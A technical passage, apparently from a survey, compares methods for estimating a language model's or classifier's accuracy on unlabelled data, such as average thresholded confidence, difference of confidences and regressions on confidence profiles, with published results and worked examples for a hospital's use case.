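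| Dataset | Accuracy before shift | Accuracy after shift | Calibration error after shift | Error of estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 94.2% | 58.6% | 31.9 | 31.6 |
| College Scorecard | 95.7% | 87.9% | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.3% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Food Stamps | 84.9% | 82.6% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Hospital Readmission | 66.6% | 62.5% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Hypertension | 67.0% | 60.4% | 14.8 | 6.2 |
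| Income | 83.1% | 81.3% | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Unemployment | 97.3% | 96.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last two columns are in percentage points. The study calls the errors mean absolute errors, but some are so small compared with the spread between batches that positive and negative errors must have cancelled. They are best read as the bias of the estimate, and the estimate for a single batch could be off by another percentage point.

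On ASSISTments, Diabetes, Hypertension and Income, the estimate was hardly better than assuming that accuracy had not changed. On College Scorecard, it predicted a drop of almost 8 points nearly exactly. Across all 16 test sets, calibration error had a correlation of 0.96 with the error in the accuracy estimate, and the correlation is still 0.90 without the very large error on ASSISTments. Calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with the error in the recall estimate. On the shifted ASSISTments data, for example, the model found 99.4% of the positive cases and the estimate of recall was nearly exact, while the estimate of precision was 37.5 points off.

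### Average thresholded confidence

If scores from a new dataset are likely to be miscalibrated, it would be convenient to have an estimator that ignores their exact values. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses only their order. The user first finds the threshold t for which the share of source scores below t equals the model's error rate on the source data:

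P_source(s < t) = 1 − A(source)

The estimate for the target data is then the share of target scores that reach the same threshold:

Â(target) = P_target(s ≥ t)

Suppose the model answers 80% of 1,000 labelled source questions correctly. The user sorts its confidence scores on those questions and puts the threshold just above the 200th lowest, so that 20% of the scores are below it. If 35% of the model's scores on the hospital's data fall below that threshold, its estimated accuracy on that data is 65%.

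The value of t depends on the scale of the scores. It could be 0.62, or −14 if the scores are summed log-probabilities. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues proved in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that two scores that rank all answers identically always give the same ATC estimate. Taking logarithms of the scores, rescaling them, or applying any other strictly increasing function therefore doesn't change the estimate. This means ATC can use log-probabilities even though they are not on the same scale as accuracy.

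Maaz and colleagues also asked when different scores produce the same ranking. With two answer options, the highest probability and the negative entropy always give the same ranking. With three or more, the rankings can differ because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options.

ATC needs scores with many distinct values. In the experiments of Kivimäki and colleagues, its accuracy estimates were off by 15 to 28 points for a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose raw confidence is the share of a few neighbouring examples that vote for its answer. With so few possible values, a threshold can't split off exactly the right share of the source data. The same would happen with a language model that states only "80%", "90%" or "95%", or if the confidence score were the agreement among five samples.

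#### When the threshold transfers

It is tempting to read ATC as a claim that answers above the threshold are correct and answers below it wrong. The method needs much less than that. On any dataset, its error is

Â − A = P(s ≥ t and wrong) − P(s < t and correct)

so it is exact when the wrong answers above the threshold are as numerous as the correct answers below it. The choice of t guarantees this balance on the source data. Nothing guarantees it on the target data, as an invented example with 1,000 answers per dataset illustrates:

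| | Answers below t | of which wrong | Answers above t | of which wrong | True accuracy | ATC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 200 | 120 | 800 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Target, error rates unchanged | 350 | 210 | 650 | 65 | 72.5% | 65% |
| Target, error rates higher | 350 | 245 | 650 | 105 | 65% | 65% |

In the second row, the hospital's questions are harder, but a given score means the same as before, with 60% of answers below the threshold wrong and 10% of those above it. ATC's estimate is 7.5 points too low, while the average of calibrated scores would be right. In the third row, the model has become more overconfident on the new questions, and ATC is exact. So ATC in effect assumes that as questions get harder, calibration worsens by exactly enough to keep the error rate equal to the share of answers below the threshold.

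This would explain why average confidence is more accurate than ATC in some studies and less accurate in others. In a simulation where Kivimäki and colleagues kept the scores calibrated by construction, average confidence was right on average, while ATC underestimated accuracy by more as the shift grew. In their straight-line experiment, the accuracy of most models fell by only 3 points at the largest shift, but ATC was off by about 6, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. Neural image classifiers usually become overconfident on unfamiliar data, and ATC has a much better record with them.

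Garg and colleagues proved that the threshold transfers in one simple setting. A classifier uses two features, one that always determines the correct label and one that is only correlated with it. If that correlation becomes stronger or weaker in the target data, ATC with the highest probability as its score still converges to the true accuracy. If the values of the first feature are instead concentrated closer to the decision boundary, ATC overestimates accuracy. They also proved that no estimator can work under every kind of shift.

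#### Results on image and text classifiers

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image classifiers and on DistilBERT, a small text model from 2019 that they trained to rate product reviews and to detect toxic comments. The table lists mean absolute errors, in percentage points, for some of their datasets. In each cell, the first figure is for raw scores and the second is for scores after temperature scaling, a common calibration method. Here, ATC uses the highest option probability as its score.

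| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photos and artistic images | 18.1 → 6.0 | 8.1 → 5.8 | 3.9 → 2.2 |
| ImageNet, artificially corrupted photos | 24.6 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 7.9 | 3.3 → 2.5 |
| Amazon reviews (text) | 8.0 → 2.4 | 2.4 → 2.3 | 1.7 → 1.6 |
| Toxic comments (text) | 16.8 → 11.0 | 13.3 → 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Entity-13, familiar subtypes | 25.0 → 10.9 | 19.1 → 10.5 | 5.4 → 3.9 |
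| Entity-13, new subtypes | 38.3 → 21.6 | 32.4 → 21.2 | 13.6 → 10.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row. Its error was still large on Entity-13 when the test images showed subtypes of each category that were absent from training, as would happen if all the dogs in training were terriers and all the dogs in the test were greyhounds. The hospital's questions could easily be new in this way.

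Maaz and colleagues used DistilBERT on tweets and banking queries to compare ATC with a fitted version of the difference of confidences. On one set of tweets, with all six emotion labels, ATC was off by 1.3 points and the difference of confidences by 3.0. On another, with all 20 emoji labels, the errors were 0.9 and 3.7 points. But the labelled and unlabelled examples came from different parts of the same dataset, so the comparison hardly tested whether the threshold transfers to other datasets.

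These models are old and small, but ATC has also done well in newer tests on classifiers. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on 197 shifts in everyday photographs and images of skin lesions. The mean error was 4.4 points for ATC, 7.3 for average confidence after temperature scaling and 10.4 for the difference of confidences. Learning a separate threshold for each predicted label reduced ATC's error to 3.5 points. Separate thresholds suit a model that sorts cases into fixed categories, but they make little sense for multiple-choice exams, where option B means something different in every question.

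The study most similar to the hospital's case uses chest X-rays. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for three conditions on three public collections and applied each classifier to the other two. Across all the estimators they tested, the error in estimated accuracy averaged 0.7 points on new images from the same collection and 5 points on images from a different one. Every estimator got worse when they changed how common one of the conditions was.

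### Difference of confidences

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, started from the observation that a classifier's average confidence is usually too high but still falls when the data get harder. They therefore use the fall and discard the level:

Â(target) = A(source) − [ conf(source) − conf(target) ]

where conf is the mean confidence on a dataset. If the model has 80% accuracy and 88% mean confidence on the source questions, and 79% mean confidence on the hospital's, confidence has fallen by 9 points and the estimate is 71%. Average confidence alone would give 79%. (Anyone who copies the formula from Garg and colleagues should know that their printed version has a sign reversed. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) has it right.)

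Rearranging the terms gives conf(target) minus the mean gap on the source data. The difference of confidences is thus average confidence with a fixed correction, 8 points in this example, and its error is the change in the mean gap:

Â − A(target) = G(target) − G(source)

If the model is 14 points overconfident on the hospital's questions instead of 8, the corrected estimate is 6 points too high, while average confidence alone would be 14 points too high. If the model is perfectly calibrated on those questions, the correction makes the estimate 8 points too low.

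The correction helps whenever the source and target mean gaps have the same sign and the target gap is more than half the size of the source gap. For example, if the gap shrinks from 8 points on the source data to 6 on the target data, the difference of confidences is off by 2 points and average confidence is off by 6. Kivimäki and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that the correction can help only if the gap grows.

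Accuracy need not fall by one point for each point of confidence. In the second version of the method, the user collects several shifted datasets with labels and fits a regression R, usually a straight line, by minimising

Σ_D ( R(conf(source) − conf(D)) − [A(source) − A(D)] )²

over those datasets D. If accuracy fell by 1.5 points for each point of confidence on them, a 9-point fall would predict a 13.5-point loss, and the estimate in the example would be 66.5%.

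Guillory and colleagues tested both versions on 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They fitted the regression on artificially damaged photos and predicted accuracy on six natural shifts, including newly collected photos, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The average error was 23 points when they assumed no change in accuracy, about 9 with average confidence, 7.2 with the simple difference and 5.0 with the fitted version. All the established measures of distance between datasets that they tried did worse than average confidence, even with a regression fitted in the same way.

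No method predicted accuracy well on ImageNet-A, a collection of photos selected because a classifier got them wrong. Accuracy there was 87 points below its usual level. Average confidence and the simple difference were both off by more than 47 points. The regression was off by 39 points when fitted on damaged photos and by 29 when fitted on natural shifts.

The fitted version depends on having the right labelled datasets. Garg and colleagues fitted it on images of familiar animal subtypes and applied it to images of new subtypes. The regression cut the error of the difference of confidences from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without any regression. A hospital with half a dozen labelled medical question sets could fit such a line, but it couldn't be sure that its own questions would lie on it.

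### Whether to calibrate the scores first

Temperature scaling, the calibration method in most of these studies, raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The user chooses T using labelled source data, and a T above 1 makes the model less confident. The temperature setting for generating text adjusts token probabilities in the same way, but temperature scaling changes only the scores, not the chosen answers. Calibrating the scores first did not consistently improve the estimates in experiments, even though the proof for average confidence assumes calibrated scores.

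Guillory and colleagues found that average confidence predicted accuracy better without temperature scaling than with it, but Garg and colleagues found the opposite a year later. In their 20 comparisons, scaling reduced the error of average confidence every time. It reduced the error of the difference of confidences in 19 and left it unchanged in the other. Scaling also improved ATC when the score was the highest probability. When the score was negative entropy, scaling made ATC worse in 6 of 19 comparisons, and its error on corrupted ImageNet photos rose from 2.6 points to 4.9.

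ATC depends only on the order of the scores, so scaling affects it only by changing that order. This can't happen with two options, which is why the toxic-comments row has a single figure for ATC, but it can with more. Suppose that, on a question with ten options, the model gives 0.91 to one option and 0.01 to each of the others. On another ten-option question, it gives 0.90 to one option, 0.10 to a second and nothing to the rest. With T = 2, the first question's top score falls to 0.51 and the second's only to 0.75, which reverses their order. The hospital's free-text answers have a single score each instead of a list of probabilities, so any strictly increasing correction of the scores would leave ATC unchanged.

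Kivimäki and colleagues took up the disagreement in their experiments with seven classifiers, using isotonic regression instead of temperature scaling. These are the mean errors over all models and degrees of shift, in percentage points:

| Estimator | Straight boundary, raw | Straight boundary, calibrated | Circular boundary, raw | Circular boundary, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
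| Difference of confidences | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| ATC | 6.6 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 12.6 |

Calibration improved the average-confidence estimate most where the raw scores were poorly calibrated, and made almost no difference for two models whose raw scores were already well calibrated. It also brought the difference-of-confidences estimate close to the average-confidence estimate. This is expected, because the two estimates differ only by the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the source data, and calibration brings that gap near zero.

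Calibration made ATC's estimates much worse on the circular boundary, mostly because of logistic regression, for which ATC's error on unshifted data rose from 2 points to 65. The cause is probably isotonic regression, which can give many different scores the same corrected value. A straight line can't separate the inside of a circle from the outside, so the corrected scores for that model were probably almost all the same, and no threshold could divide them in the right proportion.

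In other recent tests, temperature scaling had little effect on the basic version of ATC. Flühmann and colleagues tried it on chest X-rays, saw "no conclusive improvements" and left it out of their main comparison. In the 197 shifts that Li and colleagues tested, ATC had an error of 4.38 points without scaling and 4.45 with it. Scaling did help when they fitted a separate temperature and threshold for each label, reducing the error from 3.50 points to 2.93.

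The result of Guillory and colleagues still disagrees with the others, and it is hard to reconcile with their own success in subtracting the source gap, which corrects for much the same overconfidence. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that neither of the two earlier studies reported calibration errors before and after scaling, so nobody can check whether the scaling worked on the target data. Overall, the evidence favours calibrating before taking a mean, but it gives no general reason to calibrate before applying a single threshold.

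Most of the earlier experiments also used target sets of thousands or tens of thousands of examples, where chance error is close to zero. With batches of 500 in the straight-boundary test, Kivimäki and colleagues found that a typical estimate's error had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.0 points across batches. Chance error is a minor concern for the hospital's 5,000 questions, but for a single department with 100 questions it would be about 8 points either way, even without miscalibration.

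## Learning accuracy from the whole confidence profile

The estimators so far reduce the hospital's 5,000 scores to a mean or a share above a threshold and discard the rest of the distribution. In 2023, Fu and colleagues set out the problem of estimating a language model's accuracy on a new task without labels, and proposed using the whole distribution. They sort a dataset's scores into a confidence profile, then use datasets that already have labels to train a small regression model that predicts accuracy from the profile.

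Researchers had already tried such regressions on classifiers. In *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box ML Models*, Redyuk, Rukat and colleagues damaged labelled test data in known ways, recorded percentiles of the classifier's outputs, and fitted a regression to predict accuracy from those percentiles. Most predictions were off by about 1 percentage point, but users had to specify the expected kinds of damage in advance. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) applies the idea to images, using statistics such as a dataset's average image features and training on many transformed copies of one labelled set. The copies need no new labels because changes such as darkening a photo don't alter what it shows. Exam questions are harder to alter without changing the answer, and Fu and colleagues used 91 existing datasets instead.

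### From scores to percentiles

The user needs a collection of labelled datasets on which the same model has already answered the questions. For each dataset D, the user sorts the |D| scores from lowest to highest and reads off d values at equal steps:

vᵢ = the score at position |D| · i/d in the sorted list, for i = 1, …, d

If the position falls between two scores, vᵢ is a linear interpolation between them. For example, with 250 questions and d = 100, the first position is 2.5, so v₁ is halfway between the second and third lowest scores. The hospital's vector would consist of every 50th score. Because the vector has the same length for every dataset, a regression can be used to compare a set of 100 questions with a set of 5,000.

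Each labelled dataset supplies a vector and a known accuracy. The regression fits a function f to these pairs, and the estimate for an unlabelled dataset is

Â(D) = f(v₁, …, v_d)

In this invented example, each dataset has eight questions and d = 4, so the vector consists of every second score:

| Dataset | Sorted scores | Mean | Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66, 0.67, 0.69, 0.69, 0.71, 0.71, 0.73, 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67, 0.69, 0.71, 0.74 | 50% |
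| B | 0.40, 0.44, 0.46, 0.50, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.44, 0.50, 0.94, 0.98 | 75% |
| C | 0.42, 0.46, 0.49, 0.52, 0.88, 0.91, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.46, 0.52, 0.91, 0.97 | unknown |

The model is moderately confident about every answer in A and gets half of them right. In B it is nearly certain of four answers, all correct, and gets two of the other four right. An estimator that uses only mean confidence has to predict the same accuracy for both, so it will be at least 12.5 points off on one of them. ATC, which uses one point of the distribution, also fails here. A threshold learned on B would lie between 0.44 and 0.46, and every answer in A scores higher than that, so ATC would estimate 100% accuracy for A.

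The vectors do separate the two. C is 0.04 from B and 0.41 from A, so a nearest-neighbour rule predicts 75% accuracy for C. The prediction is good only if datasets with similar profiles have similar accuracies, which can't be checked from C's unlabelled scores.

Fu and colleagues report results for three kinds of regression. The first, nearest neighbours, averages the accuracies of the three training vectors closest to the new one, so it can never predict an accuracy outside the range of the labelled datasets. The second is a two-layer neural network. The third, boosted trees, adds up many small decision trees. Each tree splits on conditions such as "the 30th percentile is above 0.6" to correct the errors of the trees before it. They also tried linear regression, which did much worse than all three, and left it out of their results.

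### The experiment

Fu and colleagues ran four Meta models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters: OPT-6.7B, OPT-13B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. All four were base models, which have not been trained further to act as assistants. Of the 91 datasets, 57 were the subjects of MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. Another 21 were also multiple-choice, and the remaining 13 contained open questions that the model had to answer from memory.

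Every prompt began with three to five worked examples. By varying the examples and the wording, they made 150 prompts for each MMLU subject and 60 for each of the other datasets. Each combination of model, dataset and prompt gave one vector and one accuracy, for a total of

4 × (57 × 150 + 21 × 60 + 13 × 60) = 42,360 observations

The vectors had 20 numbers for MMLU, where many subjects have only 100 test questions, and 100 numbers elsewhere. Running the language models took about 2,000 hours on graphics processors. The regressions took 1.5 to 24 hours each on an ordinary desktop processor.

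Fu and colleagues paired four models with three collections of datasets, which gave 12 settings. In each setting, they divided the datasets into five parts, trained on four and predicted accuracy on the fifth, so that no dataset was in both the training and test data. They kept multiple-choice and open questions separate because the two have different confidence scores.

For open questions, the regression predicts F1, a score for the word overlap between the answer and the label, instead of the share of correct answers. If the label is "Kyrie Irving" and the model answers "Irving", all the words in the answer are right but half the label is missing, so the F1 is 0.67.

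The table lists mean absolute errors in percentage points. "Past average", the simplest baseline, always predicts the mean accuracy of the labelled datasets. The last column gives the size of the largest labelled sample, out of 8, 16, 32 and so on, that the best of the three regressions matched or beat.

| Datasets | Model | Mean accuracy | Boosted trees | Past average | Average confidence | Average confidence, temperature-scaled | Labels matched |
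|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OPT-6.7B | 26.7% | 3.8 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 32 |
| MMLU | OPT-13B | 26.8% | 4.5 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 32 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 31.1% | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 32 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 45.5% | 5.0 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 14.1 | 32 |
| Other multiple-choice | OPT-6.7B | 33.2% | 2.6 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 128 |
| Other multiple-choice | OPT-13B | 33.7% | 2.5 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 128 |
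| Other multiple-choice | LLaMA-7B | 39.0% | 5.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 32 |
| Other multiple-choice | LLaMA-13B | 50.3% | 11.5 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 14.0 | 8 |
| Open questions (F1) | OPT-6.7B | 17.5% | 8.1 | 8.4 | – | – | 16 |
| Open questions (F1) | OPT-13B | 19.3% | 6.0 | 18.0 | – | – | 16 |
| Open questions (F1) | LLaMA-7B | 23.7% | 7.0 | 11.6 | – | – | 16 |
| Open questions (F1) | LLaMA-13B | 29.3% | 9.0 | 13.1 | – | – | 8 |

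Over all 12 settings, the average error was 5.88 points for boosted trees, 5.94 for nearest neighbours and 7.18 for the neural network, compared with 9.8 for the past average. Boosted trees beat every baseline in all four open-question settings, where average confidence isn't available, and in four of the eight multiple-choice settings. Two of the multiple-choice wins were by less than 0.2 points.

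Fu and colleagues value the estimate at 40 labels per dataset, the mean of the last column. Two of the twelve settings have 128 labels each, and together they make up more than half of the column's total. The other ten average 22.

ATC's estimates were off by 20 to 38 points. Fu and colleagues computed one ATC estimate from each labelled dataset and averaged them. In five settings, including all four with open questions, predicting zero accuracy for every dataset would have given smaller errors. An estimate can't be too low by more than the true accuracy, so ATC must have been far too high in those settings. This can happen because a threshold that suits a dataset with widely spread scores may let through almost every answer in another, as with the threshold from dataset B in the invented example.

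### Models that were guessing

On MMLU, the past average beat all three regressions for OPT-6.7B, OPT-13B and LLaMA-7B. Random guessing on four options gives 25%, and the two OPT models averaged less than 27%. On a subject with 100 questions, luck alone would move such a model's accuracy by an average of about 3.5 points, which is also the error of the past average for OPT-6.7B. Luck has less effect on the subjects with more questions, but there can't have been much left for a regression to predict.

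LLaMA-13B was well above chance on MMLU, and its accuracy varied much more between subjects. The past average was off by 9.9 points, while boosted trees using the confidence profile were off by only 5.0. The profile clearly helped, but average confidence did nearly as well, with an error of 5.1 points, and needed no labelled datasets.

Guessing may also explain the two best results in the table. The 21 other multiple-choice datasets range from two options in WinoGrande to eight in QASC. Random guessing would average about 32% on them, and the OPT models averaged 33.2% and 33.7%. If the models scored exactly at chance on every dataset, the past average would be off by about 10 points, close to the 10.7 and 11.5 that Fu and colleagues measured.

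The profile reveals the number of options, K, because the chosen option's score can't be below 1/K. A regression could therefore use K to predict the accuracy of a model that guesses, which is about 1/K. Temperature scaling would have much the same effect, since a high temperature pushes every score towards 1/K, which could explain why it came within 0.2 points of boosted trees for OPT-13B. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, counting the options would be enough to produce most of an estimate that is as accurate as one from 128 labelled examples.

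The results for the LLaMA models fit this reading. As mean accuracy on the same 21 datasets rose to 39.0% and then 50.3%, the error of boosted trees rose to 5.2 and then 11.5 points. For LLaMA-13B, none of the regressions was clearly better than the past average, and plain average confidence beat them all. This row matters more to the hospital than the two with 128 labels, because its model would presumably score far above chance.

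The open questions are better evidence for the method. There is no chance level to read off, and the best regression beat the past average by between 2 and 12 points. (The 12 points come from OPT-13B, whose past-average error of 18.0 looks suspiciously large beside a mean score of 19.3%.)

### Few datasets and many prompts

The experiment is smaller than its 42,360 observations suggest. For open questions, each regression was trained on only 10 or 11 datasets, with 60 prompts per dataset. Changing the prompt changes the scores somewhat, but the questions stay the same, so the 60 vectors from one dataset are similar. The three nearest neighbours of a new vector may well all come from a single dataset, under three different prompts.

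Some of the datasets are also closely related. The multiple-choice collection includes the middle-school and high-school parts of the reading test RACE, and two versions of QuaRTz, one with and one without background knowledge. Among the open-question datasets, two derive from SQuAD and two from T-REx. The five-part split could put one related dataset in the training data and another in the test data. The MMLU subjects also share a format, so a held-out subject is new only in content. Errors on a dataset unlike any in the training data could be larger than those in the table.

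To use a regression, the hospital would therefore need dozens of labelled question sets in the same format as its own, with the model's answers to all of them. If it changed models or switched from multiple-choice to free-text answers, it would have to run all those sets again and fit a new regression.

### More questions, other features and the choice of prompt

The estimates improved with more unlabelled questions. With OPT-13B on the 21 multiple-choice datasets, the error of boosted trees fell from 3.92 points with 200 questions per dataset to 2.56 with 1,000. Part of this gain probably has little to do with the profile, because measured accuracy varies less by chance in larger sets. For a model with 33% accuracy, this chance variation averages about 2.7 points with 200 questions and 1.2 with 1,000. The length of the vector made little difference.

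Fu and colleagues also tried replacing the profile with the model's internal activations, averaged over all the questions in a dataset and compressed to a few dimensions. The average error over all regressions and settings was 8.3 points with activations, 6.3 with the profile and 7.4 with both. Adding activations to the profile increased the error, as often happens when a regression has many inputs and few datasets. Activations did help on MMLU with LLaMA-7B, where they reduced the error of boosted trees from 5.4 to 4.5 points, lower than the error of the past average.

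The number of worked examples in the prompt mattered little. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU, the error was 4.9 points with three examples and 5.4 with five.

If the estimates were good enough, a user could also choose the best prompt without labels by estimating each prompt's accuracy. Fu and colleagues tried this with boosted trees and got 15.6% of the possible improvement over the average prompt. If the best prompt were 10 points more accurate than average, the chosen one would be 1.6 points more accurate. In 5 of the 12 settings, the chosen prompts did no better than average. An estimator with an error of 5 points can separate easy datasets from hard ones, but the accuracies of two prompts for the same dataset often differ by less than 5 points.

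### Later tests

The closest repetition is by Wang, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data*. They used 13 open-ended tasks, 50 sets of worked examples per task, and five models, one of which, Zephyr-7B-β, had been through chat training. They built two profiles for each dataset. One contains the log-probabilities of the answers, as in the original method. The other contains the perplexity of the questions, which measures how improbable the model finds the text of a question and is lower for text that resembles its training data. The table gives the error of the best of four regressions, in percentage points:

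| Model | Past average | Log-probabilities only | Log-probabilities and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 6.2 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Phi-2 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 5.4 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 5.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| All five together | 6.7 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

When the regression used only log-probabilities, as in Fu and colleagues' method, it beat the past average for only two of the five models, and not for the chat model. With perplexity added, it beat the past average for all five. The repetition therefore supports regression on datasets, but it is some evidence against using confidence as the only input. ATC again did very badly, with errors of 31 to 41 points.

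Wang and colleagues do not say whether their five-fold split held out whole tasks. If it held out only some of the prompts for each task, the reported errors would be too low. They also found that using more unlabelled questions reduced the error, from 6.3 points with 200 questions to 2.5 with 1,600, and they recommend 400 as a compromise between accuracy and the number of questions needed.

The last row of the table comes from a single regression for all five models. Its error is 4.7 points, slightly below the 4.9-point average of the five separate errors. Using one regression might save the hospital some work when it compares several models. But all five models contributed to the training data, so the result doesn't show that the regression can be reused for a new model.

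There is reason to doubt that it can. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) applied the same technique to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two smaller instruction-tuned models. On 316 prediction tasks from 31 tables, each model read table rows as text (a patient's measurements, for example) and gave a probability for a yes-or-no outcome. For each task, the researchers reduced the probabilities to 201 percentiles. They trained boosted trees on these percentiles using a five-fold split, with all tasks from one table in the same fold.

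The tasks with the best predicted performance had probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 for GPT-4o-mini, but spread over the whole range for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A regression fitted to one model could easily mispredict the other's performance, and Ren and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own analysis.

The spread of the probabilities contained much of the useful information. Their standard deviation alone explained 61% of the variation in performance across the original 31 tasks for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama. Among all tasks where GPT-4o-mini's probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, average performance was 0.84, compared with 0.72 overall. A model that gives nearly the same probability for every row probably can't tell the cases apart. Using the full set of percentiles improved the predictions somewhat, particularly for Llama.

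These performance figures are AUCs (another name for AUROC), not accuracies, and here they measure how well the model ranks positive outcomes above negative ones. On a breast-cancer table, Llama's AUC was 0.94 while its calibration error was 0.43, so its probabilities ranked the patients well but were far from the actual rates. Predicting AUC from a profile is easier in one respect, because the overall level of the scores doesn't matter. Ren and colleagues recommend their method for choosing promising tasks and screening out poor ones, but labels are still necessary before any important use.

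In their data, only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUC was between tables, and the rest was between different tasks on the same table. A model that predicts one medical outcome well may therefore predict another from the same records badly. So the hospital can't assume that the model's accuracy on labelled medical datasets will be close to its accuracy on the hospital's own data, and the model's average past accuracy in medicine may be a poor guide.

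Other researchers predict performance without running the model on the questions. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), language models forecast benchmark scores from written descriptions. Forecasts by GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B tended to have smaller errors when the models stated higher confidence in them. When Ren and colleagues asked models to predict their own performance from a description of the task, GPT-4o's answers were somewhat related to its results, but less so than the spread of its probabilities was. The smaller models' answers were almost unrelated to their results.

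None of the three studies that trained on profiles of language-model scores tested a model that reasons at length before answering. Fu and colleagues also left out instruction-tuned models, partly because those models might have been trained on the test datasets. It is therefore still unknown how accurately a profile predicts the accuracy of a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026. Tests on newer models have mostly used other methods. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, for example, train a predictor on single answers and average its outputs over a dataset. They use at most four labelled benchmarks at a time. Those benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of labelled answers, but a regression on datasets would have at most four different sets of questions to learn from.

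## Predicting the correctness of each answer and averaging

A user with only a few labelled datasets can get more out of them by training a classifier to predict whether each answer is correct, because every labelled answer then counts as a training example. To estimate accuracy on a new dataset D, the user applies the classifier to all n answers and averages its outputs:

Â(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ P̂(xᵢ)

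where P̂(xᵢ) is the predicted probability that answer xᵢ is correct. This is average confidence again, with a learned score in place of the model's own. ATC fits the same formula if P̂ is 1 for answers above the threshold and 0 for the rest. As Li and colleagues point out, such votes are no longer calibrated scores for single answers, but their average can still serve as an accuracy estimate.

A classifier trained on single answers learns which answers are correct within the labelled datasets, but with only two datasets it has almost no evidence of how the link between score and correctness changes from one dataset to another. On its own training data, an ordinary logistic regression's average predicted probability always equals the fraction of correct answers, but its training doesn't ensure that this holds on other data. A regression on 50 datasets learns to predict accuracy on a whole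 dataset, which is what the hospital wants to know.

### Entropy Sentinel

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro call their version of this method Entropy Sentinel. It starts from the entropy trace of an answer, which is the list of next-token entropies H₁, …, H_T, one for each token the model wrote. Because traces differ in length, the researchers reduce each one to 17 numbers:

- the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the entropies, their 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, their skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and their kurtosis (how much extreme values contribute)
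- the sum of the entropies
- six numbers based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens: the average, largest and summed negative log-probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities, the lowest probability, and the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability

Three of the last six are redundant, because the geometric mean and the perplexity can both be computed from the average, and the lowest probability can be computed from the largest negative log-probability.

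One number may not be enough to summarize the entropies of an answer's tokens. Suppose one answer has ten tokens, each with an entropy of 0.2, and another has nine tokens with an entropy of 0.02 and one with 1.82. For both answers, the sum is 2.0 and the mean is 0.2, but the maximums are 0.2 and 1.82. If the high-entropy token is the result of a calculation, the maximum may be the only one of these numbers that indicates a possible error.

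The classifier takes some or all of the 17 numbers and predicts whether the answer is correct. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried logistic regression, a small neural network, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees.

### Results on ten benchmarks

The tests of this method covered nine open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to graduate-level science (GPQA) and olympiad problems (OlympiadBench). The models wrote out their working and gave a free-form answer, even on benchmarks that are normally multiple-choice. Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, graded each answer against the reference answer. A person checked 1,000 of its verdicts and agreed with 99% of them.

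For each of the nine models, they trained on every set of one to four of the ten benchmarks (10 + 45 + 120 + 210 = 385 sets) and predicted accuracy on the rest. They did this for every combination of three kinds of classifier and four selections from the 17 numbers, with and without isotonic calibration, and with and without giving correct and wrong answers equal weight. The total is 9 × 385 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 166,320 configurations.

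The table gives results for two training pairs chosen in advance. Both use a random forest on the first ten numbers in the list. Errors are in percentage points.

| Model | Easy and hard (GSM8K, OlympiadBench): MAE | Correlation | Intermediate (MATH, SciBench): MAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 3 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.99 |
| Ministral-3 3B | 7 | 0.98 | 12 | 0.94 |
| Ministral-3 8B | 8 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.93 |
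| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 0.93 | 13 | 0.98 |
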